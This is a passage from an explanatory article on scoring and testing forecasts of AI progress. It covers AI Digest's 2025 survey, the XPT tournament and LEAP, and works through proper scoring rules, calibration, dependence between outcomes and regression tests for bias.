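| 0 | Survey median | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
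| 0 | No change | 7.10 | 0.54 | 7.64 |
| 0.6 | Survey median | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | No change | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.44 |

(Rounding explains the missing 0.01 in the third row.)

The two forecasts' errors are equally uneven, because every no-change error is exactly 1 larger than the survey's. The survey's advantage therefore comes entirely from its smaller average error, 0.19 compared with 1.19. A correlation of 0.6 divides the average error's contribution to the distance by 3.4 and multiplies the contribution from unevenness by 2.5. As with any shared miss, the distance gives little weight to the failure to expect progress. It mostly penalizes both forecasts for missing that Cybench would rise so much more than SWE-bench Verified.

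The D² values are all below or near 5, the value expected from five indicators with correctly specified variances. We can infer little about the panel's skill from this, because the variance of 1 is an assumption. If the true standard deviation were half the expected gain, every D² would be four times as large, and the ratio between the two forecasts' values would stay the same. The survey's D² would then be 2.9 or 5.6, depending on the correlation.

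Using expected gains as the unit also favours panels that expect larger gains, because their errors are divided by larger numbers. Dividing by the actual gains avoids this. At zero correlation, the survey's D² is then 0.33, about a fifteenth of the 5 for a forecast of no change. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.72, about half of the 1.47 for a forecast of no change.

### Other baselines

OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the baselines for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath while the survey was open. With the later baselines, the expected gain on SWE-bench Verified is 16.3 points instead of 33, so the same 7-point miss doubles as a share of the expected gain, from −0.22 to −0.44.

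The later baselines also have problems. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified because the model had five attempts at each problem, which left 62 percent as the best score they accepted at the end of 2024. They also learned later that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent on Cybench with OpenAI's o1, while the survey materials gave 35 percent. The third row of the next table uses both corrections.

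| Baselines | Survey, ρ = 0 | No change, ρ = 0 | Survey, ρ = 0.6 | No change, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 0.72 | 7.64 | 1.41 | 3.44 |
| After o3 | 0.87 | 7.40 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| After o3, corrected | 1.59 | 9.32 | 3.16 | 5.43 |
| Corrected, original units | 0.72 | 5.32 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

The survey's D² at zero correlation is more than twice as large in the third row as in the first, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same. Most of the increase comes from Cybench, where a baseline of 45 percent shrinks the expected gain to 17 points and raises the scaled error to +1.18. But the respondents had seen a baseline of 35 percent, so 17 points isn't the gain they expected.

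The baseline is a problem because it both sets the unit for the errors and serves as the no-change forecast. The fourth row separates these two uses by keeping the original units and correcting only the no-change forecast. This seems the fairest of the four comparisons, and it puts the survey ahead by a factor of 7.3 at zero correlation and 2.3 at a correlation of 0.6.

The FrontierMath median combines answers from before and after o3, a problem that no choice of baseline fixes. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median about 30 percent below the outcome and the later group's about 10 percent above it. These are probably percentage points, because o3's 24 percent had already passed the earlier median. If so, the two groups' scaled errors were about +0.8 and −0.3 in the original units, and the near-perfect median of 40 percent came partly from mixing forecasts that were too low with others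 that were too high.

### Adding revenue and public concern

Revenue grows by multiplication, so a log scale suits it. The expected gain is ln(16/4.7) = 1.23 and the error is ln(30.4/16) = 0.64. Dividing the error by the expected gain gives a scaled error of +0.52. The same calculation for public concern gives −0.70.

With all seven indicators and the pre-o3 baselines, D² is 1.49 for the survey and 10.05 for the no-change forecast if the indicators are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.6, the values are 3.53 and 5.39, so the survey's advantage falls to a factor of 1.5. But there is little reason to expect public concern to follow benchmark scores that closely. If public concern is independent and the other six indicators keep their correlation of 0.6, D² is 2.16 for the survey and 4.01 for the no-change forecast.

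The panel's worst miss also depends on whether revenue is scored in dollars or in logarithms. In dollars, the scaled revenue error is +1.27, the worst of all seven. In logarithms, it is +0.52, and the misses on Cybench and public concern are both worse.

The survey median beats the no-change forecast in every version. Its advantage ranges from 1.3-fold to fifteenfold, and is smallest when all seven indicators are in their original units and the correlation is 0.6. Cybench always has the largest error among the benchmarks. Public concern is the only indicator on which the panel would have done better by expecting no change. The outcome was 0.625 percent, which is much closer to the no-change forecast of 0.38 percent than to the panel's 2 percent, with or without logarithms.

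However, a forecast of no change is an easy baseline to beat on benchmarks, because few people at the end of 2024 expected scores to stay the same. A forecast that extended recent trends would be a harder test.

### How often the intervals contained the outcome

If respondents judged their uncertainty well, about 80 percent of the 80 percent intervals they gave should contain the outcome over many questions. Epoch AI reports these shares:

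| Indicator | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77.5 percent) contained the outcome. That looks good compared with older research. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, mentions cases in which 90 percent intervals contained the truth only half the time.

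The 906 intervals covered only seven outcomes, so they do not amount to 906 independent tests. If all 111 people who gave a revenue interval had given the same one, the share containing the outcome would be either 0 or 100 percent, and it would provide no more evidence than one person's interval. The real respondents gave different intervals, but they read the same survey materials and many followed the same researchers, so a revenue figure that surprised one of them was likely to surprise many others.

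By a standard formula, n respondents are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between two respondents' hits and misses on a question. With 111 respondents and r = 0, the revenue result of 57.7 percent is almost six standard errors below 80 percent, which would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. With r = 0.5, the 111 respondents are worth only about two, and the result is less than one standard error below 80 percent. Nobody has estimated r for this survey, and one round is not enough to do so.

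Following a single respondent across all seven questions doesn't solve the problem, because even if the outcomes were independent, someone with perfectly calibrated 80 percent intervals would have a 15 percent chance of capturing four or fewer of the seven outcomes.

Economists can test calibration properly because they have many more outcomes. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro's study of the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1982 to 2022. The researchers concluded on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer-range ones. AI Digest's survey looked about a year ahead, so it would take many more rounds to tell which pattern its respondents follow.

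### Short timelines, long timelines and one individual entry

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI compared the two groups' forecasts on the five benchmarks using the survey's scoring system, in which higher is better. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.39, so a difference this large would be common even if the groups were equally good at forecasting.

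The t-test accounts for chance in who answered the survey, but not in how the year turned out. Both groups were scored on the same five outcomes. If SWE-bench Verified had ended at 90 percent and FrontierMath at 60, the group with higher forecasts would probably have scored better with the same answers.

AI Futures Project notes that the aggregate forecast was about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. This inference is weaker because the forecasts of people who gave later HLMI dates were at least as accurate. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to come late if they think benchmarks measure little of what human workers do.

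Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts on December 13, 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third in the ranking. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she judged her forecasts more harshly than that result suggests. They were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, somewhat too high on public concern, and much too low on revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion.

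At first she blamed her miss on misreading the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. Then she realized she had probably just multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth factor, so the misreading would have made no difference. She gives the baseline as about $4.5 billion, which implies a factor of 3.8. The same factor applied to the better baseline estimate of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, much closer to the $30.5 billion outcome she cites.

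Ten months before her 2026 forecasts were due to resolve, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Lowering them to correct for her 2025 benchmark errors would have made them worse.

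## Scoring probability forecasts of several outcomes together

The joint score for the 2025 survey left out the questions on OpenAI's risk levels because respondents had answered them with probabilities. A 60 percent forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so the evaluator needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score.

### Proper scores for a single event

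The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln p for an event that happens and −ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't. Lower is better for both. The table gives both scores for the panel's median forecasts of the three risk levels that rose in 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
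| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Weapons | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Always answering 50% | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The weapons question pulls the panel slightly below someone who answers 50 percent to everything. Three questions can't show much more than that.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 60 percent chance. If she reports q, her expected Brier score is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is smallest at q = 0.6. The absolute error, |q − o|, isn't proper. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

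The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite log score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on an easier-to-read scale. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced it in March 2026 for ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting systems. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 percent, perfect foresight scores 100 percent, and the rankings are the same as under the Brier score.

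The log scores in the table add up to 2.15, which is −ln(0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3), the log score of a joint forecast that gives all three events together an 11.7 percent chance. An evaluator who adds up log scores is therefore treating the events as independent, whether she means to or not. If the panel thought that anything that raised the weapons level would also raise the other two, its joint probability was 30 percent.

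### A score for a numerical indicator

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (G(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx.

Here y is the outcome, G(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or lower, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or lower?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. The result is in the indicator's own units. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

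The next table shows scores for four invented forecasts for OSWorld, the test of computer tasks. The panel's median forecast was 60 percent, and the outcome was 72.6 percent. The first three invented forecasts are normal distributions.

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, standard deviation 5 | 9.8 | 5.7 |
| Mean 60, standard deviation 10 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Mean 60, standard deviation 20 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
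| Exactly 60 | 12.6 | infinite |

The two rules give different forecasts the best score, although both are proper. Properness concerns the score a forecaster should expect before the outcome is known, so two proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently afterwards.

Most surveys collect a few percentiles instead of a whole distribution, and an evaluator can score those directly. For a forecaster's 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 times the gap between the percentile and the outcome if the outcome is higher, and 0.2 times the gap if it is lower. If her 80th percentile is 70, the penalty is 2.08 for an outcome of 72.6 and 0.52 for an outcome of 67.4. Averaging these penalties over all percentiles and doubling the result gives the CRPS, so an evaluator can roughly approximate it from a survey with three percentiles.

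### Four rules for joint forecasts

A joint forecast is a distribution over whole vectors of outcomes. Let y be the vector of outcomes, f the forecast density, μ and Σ the forecast's mean and covariance matrix, and X and X′ two independent random draws from the forecast. Four rules are in common use:

- logarithmic score: −ln f(y)
- Dawid–Sebastiani score: (y − μ)′Σ⁻¹(y − μ) + ln det Σ
- energy score: E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖, where ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length
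- variogram score: the sum over all pairs of indicators of (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)², where the evaluator chooses the power p

The logarithmic score is sensitive to every feature of the forecast, but it requires a complete joint density. If an outcome that the forecaster considered nearly impossible occurs, it alone can determine the result of the comparison.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means and covariances. Its first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, but unlike in the earlier calculations, the covariance matrix comes from the forecaster. She could therefore make the distance as small as she liked by claiming enormous uncertainty, so the second term, the log determinant of that matrix, penalizes greater claimed uncertainty. A symmetric revenue forecast and a skewed one with the same mean and variance get the same score.

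The energy score extends the CRPS to several indicators and equals the CRPS when there is only one. An evaluator can compute it from a list of simulated outcomes without knowing the forecast's density. Because the score uses Euclidean distances, the evaluator must first put the indicators on comparable scales.

The variogram score compares the observed gaps between indicators with the gaps that the forecast implied. It is sensitive to wrong correlations, but if a panel underestimates every indicator by the same amount after scaling, the gaps don't change and neither does the score.

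Suppose that two indicators are normally distributed with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8. To show how differently the rules respond to errors, the table gives the expected increase in each score for three faulty forecasts, compared with a correct one. The variogram score uses p = 1.

| Fault in the forecast | Log score | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both means too low by one standard deviation | +0.56 | +45% | 0 |
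| Both standard deviations 50% too large | +0.26 | +5% | +44% |
| Correlation of 0 instead of 0.8 | +0.51 | +3% | +268% |

(The log score has no natural zero, so only the difference is meaningful. The Dawid–Sebastiani score rises by twice as much as the log score in each row.)

The log score penalizes ignoring the correlation almost as heavily as getting both means wrong. The energy score penalizes it very little, less than it penalizes ranges that are 50% too wide.

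Statisticians have argued for a decade about whether this makes the energy score poor at detecting errors in correlations. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (2013), Pinson and Tastu derived an upper limit, for normal distributions, on how much the score can change when only the dependence is wrong. They found that the score discriminates poorly in this case and warned that sampling noise could make it worse as the number of variables grows. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a more sensitive alternative. But in the simulations in Ziel and Berk's *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), the energy score did comparably well at detecting forecast errors, including errors in dependence. The two findings can be reconciled, because a 3 percent difference is detectable if it is consistent and the evaluator averages over enough forecasts.

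Later studies looked more closely at how many forecasts are enough. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Marcotte and colleagues (2023), tested when each rule can detect a faulty forecast from a limited sample, and found serious shortcomings in how people commonly use these scores. *Evaluating the discrimination ability of proper multi-variate scoring rules*, by Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2024), used simulations based on real commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and found that the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better overall than the energy score.

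Financial data of this kind provide hundreds or thousands of forecasts. An annual AI survey provides one vector per round, too few for the energy score to have much chance of showing that a panel had the correlations wrong. The variogram score is more sensitive to correlations but can entirely miss a general underestimate of progress. An evaluator limited to two scores would learn most from using the energy score to measure the size of the errors and the variogram score to assess their pattern.

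### The XPT and the missing dependence

All four rules require a joint forecast, but AI surveys collect marginal ones. The evaluator must therefore decide how the indicators depend on each other, and this decision can affect the score more than the forecasts do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) illustrates this well because its forecasters missed several AI outcomes in the same direction.

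The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They first made individual forecasts, then joined teams, where they discussed their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid for persuasion. A post on biological risks by the institute and Bridget Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The biology post is almost certainly right, because it also says that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

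The AI questions covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI did so in July 2025.

Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes how a model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7 to 50 percent in the summer of 2022, during the tournament's first stage. In that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55 percent. They had raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, when the experts' median was 80 percent.

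The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes. The last three rows of the table are new calculations based on the first four.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
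| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| All four, if independent | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| All four, with correlations of 0.6 | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| All four, with the strongest possible dependence | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities puts the experts ahead of the superforecasters by a factor of about 65. But multiplication is correct only if the outcomes are independent, so that a record MATH score, for example, would not change the chance of an olympiad gold. With the strongest possible positive dependence, the least likely event never happens without the other three, so the joint probability equals the smallest of the four. The experts' advantage then falls to a factor of about 4. The row in between uses a model in which a normally distributed variable determines each outcome and every pair of these variables has a correlation of 0.6, which puts the experts ahead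 by a factor of about 6.

Even the ranking of the two groups depends on how each thought the outcomes were related. Suppose that the superforecasters expected the four outcomes to arrive together or not at all, while the experts thought they were unrelated. The superforecasters' joint probability would be 2.3 percent and the experts' 0.2 percent, so the superforecasters would have made the better joint forecast despite giving each outcome a lower probability. The published probabilities can't rule this out. If the evaluator assumes the same dependence for both groups, the experts' joint forecast is always better.

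The single probabilities are presumably the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, every event scored is one that happened, and a group that predicted absurdly high scores would have beaten both the experts and the superforecasters. A low probability still means that the outcome surprised the group. A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should average about 50 percent in the long run, but the experts averaged 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

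If the four outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as little as 9.7 percent about once in a thousand tries. If they are perfectly correlated, this would happen about once in ten. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reports that some forecasting experts see no special problem with AI because of this possible correlation. They think years of underestimates may amount to "one big correlated failure", with no reason to expect another. Others think the standard method of starting from historical base rates works unusually badly for AI. Four related outcomes from one tournament can't settle the disagreement, because both views explain them equally well.

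A third of the way from benchmarks to the rest of the tournament, the picture changes sign.

Both groups expected too much from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A general optimism or pessimism about technology therefore can't explain the errors. An evaluator who assumes positive dependence among the AI questions shouldn't extend that assumption to all the other questions.

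Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

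These comparisons cover climate, nuclear and biological questions as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits the MATH benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a no-change forecast would have beaten the participants on AI.

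### What individual answers already reveal

An evaluator who has each respondent's answers can see which forecasts correlate across people. In the XPT, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear catastrophes. Some people expect more disasters of every kind, so this pattern doesn't show that participants thought one catastrophe would cause another.

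But disagreement between people does matter for the panel's combined forecast. If the evaluator pools the respondents' distributions into one, the covariance of the pooled distribution is the average covariance within respondents' forecasts plus the covariance between their means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the total variation in its forecasts. If that split holds for two indicators, their pooled correlation is about the average of the correlation within respondents' forecasts and the correlation between their means. Suppose the correlation between means is 0.6, and the correlation that a typical respondent expects is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.8. The pooled correlation then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which is still a wide range, and the evaluator can narrow it only by asking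 respondents what correlation they expect.

### Conditional questions

The most direct way to learn how forecasters think two outcomes are related is to ask how likely one is if the other occurs. The joint probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The superforecasters gave 2.3 percent to the olympiad gold and 9.3 percent to the MATH result. Their joint probability was 0.2 percent if they considered the two unrelated, and 2.3 percent if they were sure that any system able to win gold would also reach that MATH score. The evaluator could have worked out their joint probability by also asking how likely the MATH result was given an olympiad gold.

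For numerical indicators, a forecaster could answer a question such as "If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) ends the year at your 80th percentile, what is your new median for revenue?" With normal distributions, the correlation equals the shift in her revenue median divided by the distance from her original median to her 80th percentile for revenue. If her original median is $60 billion, her 80th percentile is $70 billion, and she raises her median to $66 billion under the assumption, the implied correlation is 6/10, or 0.6. Revenue forecasts are usually skewed, so taking logarithms first would be safer.

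AI forecasting projects have used conditional questions mostly to connect near-term indicators to distant or dramatic events. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that automated AI research would greatly speed up progress, given various hypothetical test results. An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. To score a vector of benchmarks and revenue, the evaluator instead needs to know how the near-term indicators are connected to each other.

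The number of questions grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Seven indicators form 21 pairs, and seven yes-or-no events have 128 possible combinations. Respondents' patience is limited. A commenter on the XPT announcement cites dropout rates of 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could work through a thousand combinations, which people could not. But it also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

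A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition never occurs, and it doesn't specify causes. If high benchmark scores make a forecaster expect high revenue, she may think that better models earn more, or that heavy investment drives both. The difference doesn't matter for scoring a joint forecast, but it would matter to a government deciding whether to intervene.

### Scenarios, and the dispute over LEAP's question

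Using scenarios takes less work, because one probability can cover many indicators. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks each of two milestones has an 80 percent chance if progress is fast and a 10 percent chance otherwise, and that the milestones are independent within each scenario. Each milestone then has an overall probability of 26 percent. The chance of both is 15 percent, more than twice the 7 percent she would get by multiplying their overall probabilities.

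The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked what share of the panel would choose each of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 as "best matching" the level of AI progress. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, but corrected this in December 2025 after two critics objected on the Effective Altruism Forum.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that readers and respondents could easily confuse: whether progress will be rapid, whether most panelists will choose "rapid", and what share of them will. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Under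 absolute error it would be 20 percent. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a question that ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said publicly that he had misread it.

The institute chose this format because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a number to score. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, argued that the format also separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from his forecast of what his peers will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses questions whose answers arrive too slowly for ordinary scoring, and one response is to have forecasters predict each other's judgments. titotal accepts that scorable questions are useful but points out that a single number can't separate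 beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. The suggested remedy is to ask for the plain probability first, then add questions about the panel that can be scored.

Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raises a separate problem with the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard worries that this high starting point pushes respondents towards expecting more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This answers the complaint that the list left out some futures, but not the worry about anchoring, which only a comparison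 of different wordings could test.

The phrase "best matching" also makes it hard to evaluate forecasts of how outcomes depend on each other. A world with excellent software agents and clumsy robots has to go into one of the three scenarios, so the answer doesn't show which capabilities arrived together. Scenarios would be more useful for joint scoring if respondents also forecast each indicator within each scenario.

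### Joint ranges

Survey designers could also ask forecasters for the chance that several outcomes all fall within the ranges they have already given. For two 80 percent intervals, this chance is 64 percent if the indicators are independent, and it must be between 60 and 80 percent however they are related. Most people round to the nearest 5 or 10, so their answers would reveal little about the dependence. The answers also can't show its direction, because under a strong negative correlation, as under a strong positive one, both outcomes tend to fall inside their intervals or both outside.

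A better question is "How likely is it that both indicators end above your medians?" The answer is 25 percent if the indicators are independent, 50 percent if they always move together and 0 if they always move in opposite directions. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the answer is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, so a correlation of 0.6 gives about 35 percent. Respondents can understand the question without knowing statistics, and the evaluator can score the answer with the Brier rule.

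In AI Digest's 2025 survey, five of the seven numerical outcomes ended above the panel's medians. For 10 of the 21 possible pairs, the answer to "Will both outcomes end above their medians?" would therefore have been yes. These 10 results aren't independent, because the pairs all come from the same five outcomes.

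## Testing for systematic bias

In AI Digest's 2025 survey, five of the seven outcomes ended above the panel's median forecasts, which is only weak evidence that the panel generally forecasts too low. If each outcome had an even chance of ending above or below its median, at least five of the seven would fall on the same side 45 percent of the time, and positive correlation between the outcomes makes such a split even more likely. To distinguish systematic bias from an unusual year, an evaluator needs errors from many rounds and a clear idea of what to look for in them.

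### Bias, inefficiency and inaccuracy

*A test of the joint efficiency of macroeconomic forecasts* (Behrens, Pierdzioch and Risse, 2018) distinguishes three properties of forecasts. A panel is biased if its average error differs from zero. It is inefficient if its errors were predictable from information it had at the time. Tests of weak efficiency check only past errors, while tests of strong efficiency also check other information. Accuracy depends only on the size of the errors.

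Three invented panels that forecast the same benchmark for six years show the difference:

| Panel | Errors (points) | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +3, +1, +2, +3, +1 | +2 | 4.7 |
| B | −9, +2, +8, −7, −3, +9 | 0 | 48 |
| C | −4, −5, −3, +3, +5, +4 | 0 | 16.7 |

Only Panel A is biased, and it is also the most accurate. Panel B's errors are large but have no obvious pattern. Panel C's forecasts were too high for three years and then too low for three, so the direction of its last error usually predicted the direction of its next one.

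The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. For Panel A this is 4 + 0.7, so adding 2 points to every forecast would remove most of its inaccuracy. Adding a constant would not help Panel B. Its year-to-year task may have been harder than its critics think, or it may have forecast badly, and a bias test can't distinguish between these explanations.

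### Tests for a single indicator

The simplest test, which economists associate with Holden and Peel (1990), checks whether the average error is zero. As a regression it is

A − F = b0 + u,

where A is the outcome, F the forecast, b0 a constant and u the part of the error that varies from round to round. The estimate of b0 is the average error. Dividing it by its standard error, s/√n for n rounds whose errors have standard deviation s, gives a t-statistic. The invented panel from the opening section had benchmark errors of −1, +3 and +7. Its average error is 3 and its standard error is 4/√3 = 2.3, so its t-statistic is 1.3. With only three rounds, an unbiased panel would get a t-statistic at least that far from zero about 32 percent of the time.

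Mincer and Zarnowitz had proposed a more demanding test in 1969:

A = b0 + b1F + u.

The null hypothesis is that b0 = 0 and b1 = 1, so that outcomes equal forecasts apart from noise. Suppose a panel forecasts gains of 10, 20 and 30 points in three years, and the actual gains are 15, 20 and 25. The average error is zero, so the Holden–Peel test does not detect the bias. But the line through these points is A = 10 + 0.5F. The panel exaggerates the differences between years, so a reader should expect a gain of 25 when the panel forecasts 30.

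If outcomes are always twice the forecast, b0 is 0 and b1 is 2. In logarithms, the same bias gives ln A = 0.69 + ln F, which has a slope of 1 and a nonzero constant. The logarithmic version suits revenue better, but the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Both tests assume that forecasters report means. Honestly reported medians of a skewed quantity will have a nonzero average error. If Cotra's beliefs about revenue matched the crude three-point version used earlier and were exactly right, the errors in her median forecasts would still average +$47 billion. For medians, it is safer to count how often the outcome exceeds the forecast, which should be half the time. But counting is a weaker test, and needs about one and a half times as many rounds as averaging when errors are normally distributed.

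Sinclair, Stekler and Carnow, in *A New Approach for Evaluating Economic Forecasts*, applied the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression to the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2011. For current-quarter growth, the average forecast was 2.33 percent and the average outcome was 2.63 percent, with a p-value of 0.04. For next-quarter growth, the averages were 2.66 and 2.63 percent, with a p-value of 0.99. The next-quarter averages were closer because errors in recessions and expansions cancelled out, not because the forecasters predicted that quarter better, as the next section discusses.

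### Errors on several indicators

To test several indicators together, Sinclair and colleagues extend the Holden–Peel test to a vector autoregression, a set of regressions in which each indicator's current error depends on the previous errors of all of them:

eₜ = c + Beₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here eₜ is the vector of forecast errors in round t, c is a vector of constants and B is a matrix of coefficients on the previous round's errors. For a panel that forecasts a benchmark score and revenue, the benchmark equation is:

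benchmark error = constant + b₁₁ × last benchmark error + b₁₂ × last revenue error + noise.

If the forecasts are unbiased and weakly efficient, the constants and all the entries of B are zero. For an AI panel, each kind of departure would have a different meaning:

- A positive constant in the benchmark equation means that the panel expects too little progress even after a round in which it made no errors.
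- A positive own lag, b₁₁, means that an underestimate tends to follow an underestimate, so the panel adjusts too slowly. A negative own lag means that it overcorrects, for example by raising its forecasts too far after a surprising year.
- A positive cross-lag, b₁₂, means that the panel tends to underestimate benchmark scores in the year after it underestimated revenue. It may have overlooked that revenue pays for the computing power behind later models. Economists say that one error "Granger-causes" the other, but they mean only that it helps to predict it.

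The constant equals the average error only if the lag coefficients are zero. With a constant of 1 point and an own-lag coefficient of 0.5, errors average 2 points, because half of each underestimate carries over into the next round. An indicator's forecasts can be biased even if its constant is zero, because errors in another indicator's forecasts can carry over through a cross-lag.

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the previous error in current-quarter growth forecasts did not help predict the next one (p = 0.50), but the previous errors on unemployment and inflation did (p = 0.03). A test of growth forecasts alone would have missed this.

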